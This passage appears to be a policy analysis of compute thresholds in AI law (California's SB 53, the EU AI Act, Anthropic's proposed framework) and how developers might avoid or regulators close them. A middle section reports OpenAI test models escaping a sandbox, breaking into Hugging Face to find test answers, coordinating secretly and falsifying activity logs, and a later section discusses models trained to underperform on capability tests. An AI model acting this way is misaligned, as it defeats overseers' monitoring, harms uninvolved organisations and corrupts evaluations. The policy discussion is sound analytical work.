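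A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had described the leading models very differently. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with those models and would burden smaller developers.

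Both statements could be true. Sacks may have had other companies' models in mind, or the Claude models that McCandlish's "most" leaves out. If both are true, some Claude models compete with models that took more than ten times as much compute. That would be a lead of at least a year over rivals who also work hard on efficiency if algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, or at least two and a half years if it is 2.5-fold. A simpler explanation is that 10^27 overstates the compute used for most leading models. It is about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run in its mid-2026 summary.

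Each speaker also had a reason to prefer his number. Anthropic was asking for a lower threshold, and small totals make the current one look outdated. A large total for the leading models supported Sacks's argument that a threshold of 10^25 would cover far more than those models.

### Estimates for other developers

Most leading developers do not publish their totals, so the figures in circulation are outside estimates. These come from Epoch AI, except that the one for GPT-5 follows from Epoch AI's remark that it took roughly a fifth as much compute as Grok 4:

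| Model | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 10^26 | Comparison with Grok 4 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |
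| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25, between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 | Company remarks about cost |

Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute spans almost the entire gap between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI based the estimate only on Anthropic's indication that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Observers have disagreed about which companies have crossed the American threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. Ten months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing it was no secret that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and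 Consumer Protection*, 2026). If Bauer-Kahan meant compute alone, her claim conflicts with the estimate for Grok 3, which is one of the firmer ones. She may have meant the compute and revenue tests together, or the amount of harm that makes an incident reportable.

European law adds little public information about training compute. A provider notifies the Commission, not the public, and need only establish that a model has passed 10^25, not whether it has also passed 10^26. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's inclusion does not reveal how much compute was used to train it. Outsiders can infer even less from a company's signing of the EU's Code of Practice, because the signatories in 2025 included small companies with no model anywhere near the threshold as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

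### What avoidance would predict

If developers are shrinking training runs to avoid the law, compute totals should cluster just below a threshold from about the time the duties begin, mainly at companies without a covered model. If runs are smaller only because methods are improving, the totals should be spread widely below the threshold.

Estimates of training compute do not cluster just below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, as one would expect if developers were limiting training to stay under it. None of the 25 numerical estimates in Epoch AI's list falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI gives no number for another eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of those could lie in that range.

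GPT-5 is not on the list, and its implied total is almost exactly at the threshold. OpenAI had little motive to aim for that total, because no American compute threshold was in force when it released the model in August 2025. President Trump had already revoked the federal order, and California had not yet enacted SB 53, though OpenAI could have anticipated the bill. A model can end up near a legal threshold by accident, and a few more such cases would be easy to mistake for bunching.

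The timing of other models doesn't suggest avoidance either. xAI released Grok 3 the month after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it must have done most of the training while the order's reporting duty was in force, and the model used more than four times the threshold amount of compute. The estimates put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 at 3.4 to 5 × 10^25, and all three came out before SB 53 became law. So Anthropic was probably already training good models well below 10^26 when it had no duties to avoid, and its 2026 models may just continue that practice.

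If even one Claude model exceeded 10^26, as the word "most" suggests, Anthropic already has a large developer's duties and gains little by keeping another model below the threshold. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which makes it unlikely that it is deliberately staying under 10^26.

No public document shows a developer choosing the size of a training run to stay below a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because few people outside the companies would see such a document. Direct evidence of motive would have to come from inside a company, in planning documents or testimony.

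### Testing the European threshold

More models lie near 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI's list is poorly suited to showing whether they cluster just below that threshold. Epoch AI looked for models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so its list leaves out the models just below. A proper test needs equally thorough coverage of models above and below the threshold. Many of the missing models are probably among the 22 that Epoch AI thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out being above it.

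Epoch AI mentions some models a little below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta trained Llama 3 70B with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24. Yi Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Movie Gen, a video generator from Meta, were also just under the threshold. All four models date from 2024, before the European duties applied. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 405B that year with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold, so the company evidently had no policy of staying below it.

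The search also focused on the companies least likely to avoid the law. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed seven developers with large amounts of hardware, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but checked others only briefly or through leaderboards. An established company with no covered model has the strongest motive to avoid the law, but it might publish no test scores and so never enter the database.

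### How estimation error hides bunching

Epoch AI marks only nine of its 25 estimates as high-precision. One of the others, for Inflection-2.5, reaches the European threshold only because of an assumption. The start-up Inflection reported that the model took 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI entered 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that figure. The adjustment is reasonable only if Inflection's methods had not improved much between the two models.

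Estimates of training compute from test scores are less accurate. When Epoch AI checked its method on models with known totals, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B and 2 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, about two and three times the true figures. Both estimates were above the European threshold, although the models themselves were below it.

As a rough illustration, suppose ten developers each train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations to stay below the American threshold of 10^26. Suppose also that outside estimates miss by a factor of 2.2 on average, as in Epoch AI's check, and are as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about five of the ten will appear to be above the threshold, and only one or two will appear between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26, where an analyst would look for models trained to stay just below it.

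Suppose that, without a threshold, developers' training runs would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that every developer who wants to use up to 1.4 times the threshold compute shrinks the model to just below it. The true compute totals would then show twice the usual number of models in the range just below the threshold and none in the range just above. With the same errors, the estimated totals would show only about 1 per cent more models just below than just above. An analyst would need tens of thousands of models near the threshold to detect that difference, and developers worldwide have produced only a few dozen.

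So the lack of a cluster below the thresholds in the public data is almost no evidence against small-scale avoidance. Timing and motive are more informative, and for xAI and Anthropic they point to other explanations. For companies without a covered model, the data are too poor to draw a conclusion. Accurate totals from developers would quickly improve the evidence. If Anthropic published its 2026 training-compute totals to within 5 per cent, a dozen numbers would be a better test for avoidance than any larger set of outside estimates.

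### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Critics have cited the case as a failure of SB 53, but it is less clear that the compute threshold was the cause.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack. The company switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers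 to the test and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other methods.

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reports that many copies of the models coordinated through message boards without human involvement. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. An OpenAI representative told the hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

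The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that the search found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, and asked whether the amount of training used to define frontier models was still right.

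### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 could have excluded the Hugging Face case because the models had too little training compute, because the event was not a reportable incident, or because OpenAI had not released one of the models. Officials have not clearly said which.

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the state's Office of Emergency Services, whether any incident reports had arrived. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier. He could have meant the thresholds that no company met when the law passed or the deaths or damage that an incident must threaten, since she had mentioned both. Her next question combined the compute, money and harm conditions, and Snow answered only that the office was still evaluating the thresholds.

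A spokesperson for the office later pointed to the definition of an incident, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That fits the analysis by Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The remaining kind requires no harm, but the event must meet several conditions together:

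| Condition | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The model is a frontier model, with more than 10^26 operations | Unknown, because OpenAI has published no totals for the models |
| It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably met, on later evidence |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably met |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

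When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published an investigation of the case. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log comes close to the ordinary meaning of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

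One kind of incident the law covers requires no harm, and the law's exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED goes too far when it says that the law covers only incidents that injure, kill or cause catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that it planned for an attack on a real company.

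The condition on catastrophic risk is therefore the most likely obstacle. SB 53 defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of that. A regulator could have argued that the condition was met, because it concerns what an incident reveals about future risk, and because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe might happen. Snow himself told the hearing that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own.

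The law's failure to cover this case cannot be due only to the models being unreleased, because OpenAI had already released one of the two it named, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's status as a frontier developer depends on training, as the National Law Review notes, and none of the four kinds of incident requires a release. That explanation probably comes partly from OpenAI's own proposal. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. However, a model still in training might not yet have reached 10^26 operations.

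The compute threshold is harder to rule out. If GPT-5 took about 10^26 operations and Anthropic was building frontier models with less, GPT-5.6 Sol could well have been below the threshold. OpenAI's status as a frontier developer would not have settled the matter, because each of the four definitions refers to a frontier model. The "non frontier" Claude model that Guru mentioned may have been exempt for this reason, if she was using the term in its legal sense.

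Still, the evidence favours the view that the definition of an incident excluded the Hugging Face case. The office's later statement concerns the type of event, and Snow told the hearing that the state had briefed developers on their reporting obligations after the incidents, which would have been odd if it thought they had no covered models. The state's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also fits this view. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the report, lists recommendations including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and the power to order a shutdown. This support is indirect, since California might want wider reporting whatever had excluded the case.

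State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The two bills had the same compute threshold, so his claim can be true only if something other than training compute kept the incident outside SB 53.

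## Rules that are harder to train around

A different compute threshold probably would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because the main obstacle seems to have been California's definition of an incident. But it would change which models the law covers, and lowering the threshold is the simplest way to cover more.

### A lower threshold for large developers

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current American threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it.

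When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable start but said it might miss some powerful models.

A threshold of 10^25 would cover the distilled student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, and the smaller model that makes up for less training by reasoning longer. It would still miss DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Progress would cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or in about two and a half years if it improves 2.5-fold a year.

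Lowering the threshold also gives developers near it more reason to shrink their runs, because runs of that size cost less. Suppose the new duties cost $10 million and a dollar buys 10^18 operations. By the earlier formula, a developer gains by shrinking its run to 10^25 operations if its preferred run is up to 2.7 times that size. With a threshold of 10^26, it gains only if its preferred run is up to 1.5 times the threshold. But a company with $500 million in AI revenue would have to keep all its models below 10^25 to escape the duties, and would probably fall well behind its rivals.

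David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objects that the lower figure would cover too many companies. He was responding to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that he also argues established companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

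Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered such critics in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries to slow frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a revenue or spending threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the draft keeps the framework's size conditions, they exempt most start-ups. The developers in this table are invented:

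| Developer | Largest model | SB 53 | Anthropic's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with $5 billion in AI revenue | 9.5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue, spending $200 million on research | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with no revenue, spending $600 million on research | 2 × 10^26 | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered |
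| Start-up with no revenue, spending $1.5 billion on research | 2 × 10^26 | Covered, with lighter duties | Covered |
| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |

Sacks's objection is therefore weak for ordinary start-ups but stronger for the software company in the last row. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million and should get cheaper, while Anthropic would raise its revenue threshold only with inflation, so more companies of this kind would qualify over time. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the $500 million threshold. WIRED wrote that a handful of well-funded ones might.

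The start-up in the third row would have fewer duties than it has now, although its model was trained with twice the compute of the current American threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which could leave the start-up with no duties. Cimino has promised to revise the clause.

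Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. A developer can't avoid liability by training differently, because liability depends on harm, not compute. But courts act after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than a start-up could pay. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that compute might still matter, because courts could treat a large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

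### Updating the threshold

Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. The European Commission already has a stronger power under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which lets it amend the threshold by delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3) mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

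An earlier version of SB 53 went further and let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the loss of that power among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the legislature instead, and the first are due by January 1, 2027. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still opposed it.

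Whoever has the power to update the threshold still has to decide which way to move it. Dean Ball, who wrote Hyperdimensional's 2024 article against compute thresholds and now works at OpenAI, described this as a dilemma. If the threshold rises with the largest training runs, it covers only the biggest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it stays at 10^26, much of the industry eventually exceeds it as computing gets cheaper.

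No single threshold can serve both aims for long. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 and keeps pace with them reaches 2 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a threshold that stays at the same level of capability falls to 1.6 × 10^25 over the same period, less than a hundredth of the first figure.

Anthropic's combination of a low threshold and an exemption for smaller companies spares most of the industry, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

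The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed from their Great American AI Act draft, would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This would help them keep smaller firms exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it wouldn't help against distillation or better training methods, which require a lower threshold. The Great American AI Act draft has admirers among people worried about AI risk. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on all 269 pages, calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

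Lawmakers who lower a threshold also have to decide whether the new one applies to existing models. If it doesn't, developers have a reason to finish training before the change takes effect. If it does, a company may face new duties for a model it designed to stay below the old threshold.

### Regulating the company

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base frontier AI rules mainly on the developer rather than its models. The rules could cover a company based on, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. The duties would apply largely to the company's procedures and activities. A large company could not escape the rules by distilling a model, stopping a run early or shifting computation from training to use, because none of these would change its status.

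Ball's article also argues that companies generally want to grow, whereas they want to cut compute anyway because it is a cost. This holds for large reductions in a company's size, but the banks that stayed just below $10 billion in assets gave up a little growth to avoid a rule. AI companies with revenue slightly above $500 million might hold it down in the same way. The leading developers earn too much for this to be worthwhile.

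Company tests in current American law do not have the effect the Carnegie Endowment wants, because they apply in addition to a compute threshold. A developer can avoid the full duties under SB 53 by staying below either threshold, and Anthropic's framework has the same structure. Requiring both conditions protects small companies, but developers can still avoid the full duties by staying below the compute threshold. To prevent that, a law would have to cover companies that meet either condition, or drop the compute condition.

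A company could also structure its ownership or accounts to stay below a size test. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, but a large company could fund an independent laboratory, take a minority stake and buy the finished model. Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that starts selling in January and earns $2 billion by December does not count as large until the following year. Anthropic's framework refers to "AI-derived" revenue, which a software company could reduce on paper by including AI features in a subscription at no extra charge. Research spending is harder to hide, but a company might classify some of it as the cost of running products.

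Ball's draft statute counts users instead. A developer would qualify by averaging 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months. The draft adds up users across similar products and affiliates, so a company could not stay below the threshold by selling one model under several names. But a product that attracted 50 million users at launch would take six months to reach the average, and a dangerous model that a company used only internally would never reach it.

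*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes regulating how a company uses all its chips, to slow frontier development rather than to define covered models. One option would require companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares. A developer would gain nothing under this rule by moving computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but it might pay a friendly customer to generate training data and record the work as outside use.

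Size tests have made AI laws easier to pass, but the laws are still controversial. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that Illinois's SB 315 applies only to the largest developers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, including a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but it passed the Illinois House unanimously.

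### Regulating tested capability

A law could instead cover any model that reaches a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities. Such a rule would target those abilities directly, whereas compute is only a proxy for them. A distilled or heavily fine-tuned model would be covered if it could do what lawmakers fear, regardless of how much compute its training used. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a capability-based definition. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

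Developers already include tests in some of their own proposals. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025 would have combined evaluation results with compute, training cost, revenue and research spending. But the details are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's federal blueprint gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds or methods of measurement.

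A test score is easier to manipulate than a compute total. As Heim and Koessler warned, a developer could train a model to do badly on a test without removing the ability being tested. It could also test the model with a small inference budget. AISI's experiments suggest that this could lower the score enough to change whether the rule covers the model.

An evaluator can detect some deliberate underperformance by briefly fine-tuning the model on the task. If the score rises much more than brief training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. This requires access to the model's parameters, or at least the developer's cooperation. The evaluator also needs questions that the developer has not seen, so Lifland and colleagues recommend keeping some of the tests private.

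Developers can also exploit chance to avoid a rule based on test scores. Suppose a law covers models that answer at least half of 200 questions correctly, and a model's true success rate is 52 per cent. It will score below half about a quarter of the time. If the developer can hire three evaluators, each with its own 200 questions, and submit only the lowest score, the model will escape the law about 60 per cent of the time. Requiring the developer to submit every result removes most of this advantage.

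Anthropic's framework warns against this kind of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. According to Hashim, the draft bill is weaker and lets evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require licences. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least burdensome audits. The draft would also deny the Commerce Department the power to set standards for evaluators.

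Even with better tests, a capability trigger couldn't put security requirements in place at the start of a training run, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

### Compute first, tests second

Compute figures are available earlier than test results, but tests are more accurate, which is a reason to use compute first and tests second. Developers above a fairly low compute threshold would notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, and only those whose models scored well would face the heavier duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute in this limited way, to trigger further scrutiny.

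This arrangement also weakens the motive to shrink a run. Suppose notification and testing cost $100,000 at a threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer then benefits from shrinking its run only if the size it would otherwise choose is less than about 1.15 times the threshold, compared with 2.7 times if the full $10 million in duties begins there. The smaller steps that replaced the $50 billion threshold for banks had a similar effect.

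Lawmakers can more easily set the first threshold low because a university that crosses it by accident has to run some tests but not write a safety framework. The developer still has an incentive to do badly on the tests. A model below the first threshold, such as a student model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations on a strong teacher model's answers, would also escape both stages.

### Designation and anti-avoidance clauses

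The European Commission can designate a student model trained with less compute than the threshold as a model with systemic risk. In principle, it can do this however the provider stayed below the threshold, because the decision need not depend on compute. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and it hears mainly from providers above the threshold. To avoid designation, a provider near the threshold would have reason to publish fewer test scores and to stay below 10,000 business users in the EU.

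A law can also cover models that perform as well as those above the compute threshold. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if developers could expect them to perform as well as a model trained with more than that in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the clause was meant to handle algorithmic improvements. It would also have covered distilled and fine-tuned models.

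The clause had two problems. No known model had exceeded 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one. It would also have covered smaller and smaller companies. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a model that matches the 2024 standard in 2028 would take about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost less than $3 million at the price in the earlier examples. SB 1047 let developers claim an exemption for models that could not cause massive harm, which would have helped some of these companies but given them more paperwork. The text in AGORA relies on compute and cost instead.

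Narrower clauses can close particular gaps. Under SB 53, for example, two companies can probably divide a model's training without either becoming a frontier developer. A legislature could fix this by giving the duties to whichever company brings the model's total compute above the threshold. Companies that build on other developers' models would then need to know those models' compute totals, and might avoid models already close to the threshold. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to disclose their models' totals.

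Many tax systems have a general rule against arrangements designed to avoid tax. A similar rule for compute thresholds would be more flexible, but enforcing it would require evidence of motive, which is scarce, and it could not cover a company that simply trains more efficiently.

American legislatures have so far dropped more clauses of this kind, including New York's on distillation, than they have kept. CSIS finds a similar pattern in state AI bills generally, where the more demanding versions failed and modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

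### Duties during training

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law's duties to begin during training and testing, before a model is finished. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

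These duties would help with a teacher model that a company never releases, because monitoring would begin before the teacher produced any answers for its students. They would not apply to students trained with less than 10^26 operations. A developer might also begin a run with a stated plan of 9 × 10^25 operations and later extend it, which would delay the duties until most of the training was over. Applying the duties to every large run by a company that already has a frontier model would prevent that company from delaying them this way, but other companies still could.

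California's own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November and also recommended independent testing throughout training. Unless the legislature also changes the definition of a frontier model, developers could avoid the new duties as they can the existing ones, by staying below the compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

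### The remedies and the four routes

| Remedy | Run just under the line | Fine-tuning and other post-training | Distillation | More inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 for large developers | Moves the line to a weaker model | Little effect | Covers students above 10^25 | Covers more of the smaller models that rely on it |
| Power to update the threshold | Helps if officials can lower it | Little effect | Helps if officials can lower it | Helps if officials can lower it |
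| Company size alone | Closed for large companies | Closed for large companies | Open to small companies using another's teacher | Closed for large companies |
| Tested capability | Closed if the tests are sound | Closed if developers repeat the tests after updates | Closed if the tests are sound | Closed only if the tests use large budgets |
| Low compute threshold, then tests | Weaker motive to shrink | Closed above the first threshold | Open to students below the first threshold | Depends on the test budget |
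| Official designation | Closed if the regulator notices the model | Same | Same | Same, if the regulator considers large budgets |
| Clause covering equivalent performance | Closed for models that match the standard | Same | Same | Unclear, because the budget affects performance |
| Adding up compute across companies | No effect | Closes the gap between companies | No effect unless the law counts the teacher | No effect |
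| Duties during training | No effect | Covers later training of frontier models | Covers the teacher, not the student | No effect |
| Product liability | Applies after harm | Applies after harm | Applies after harm | Applies after harm |
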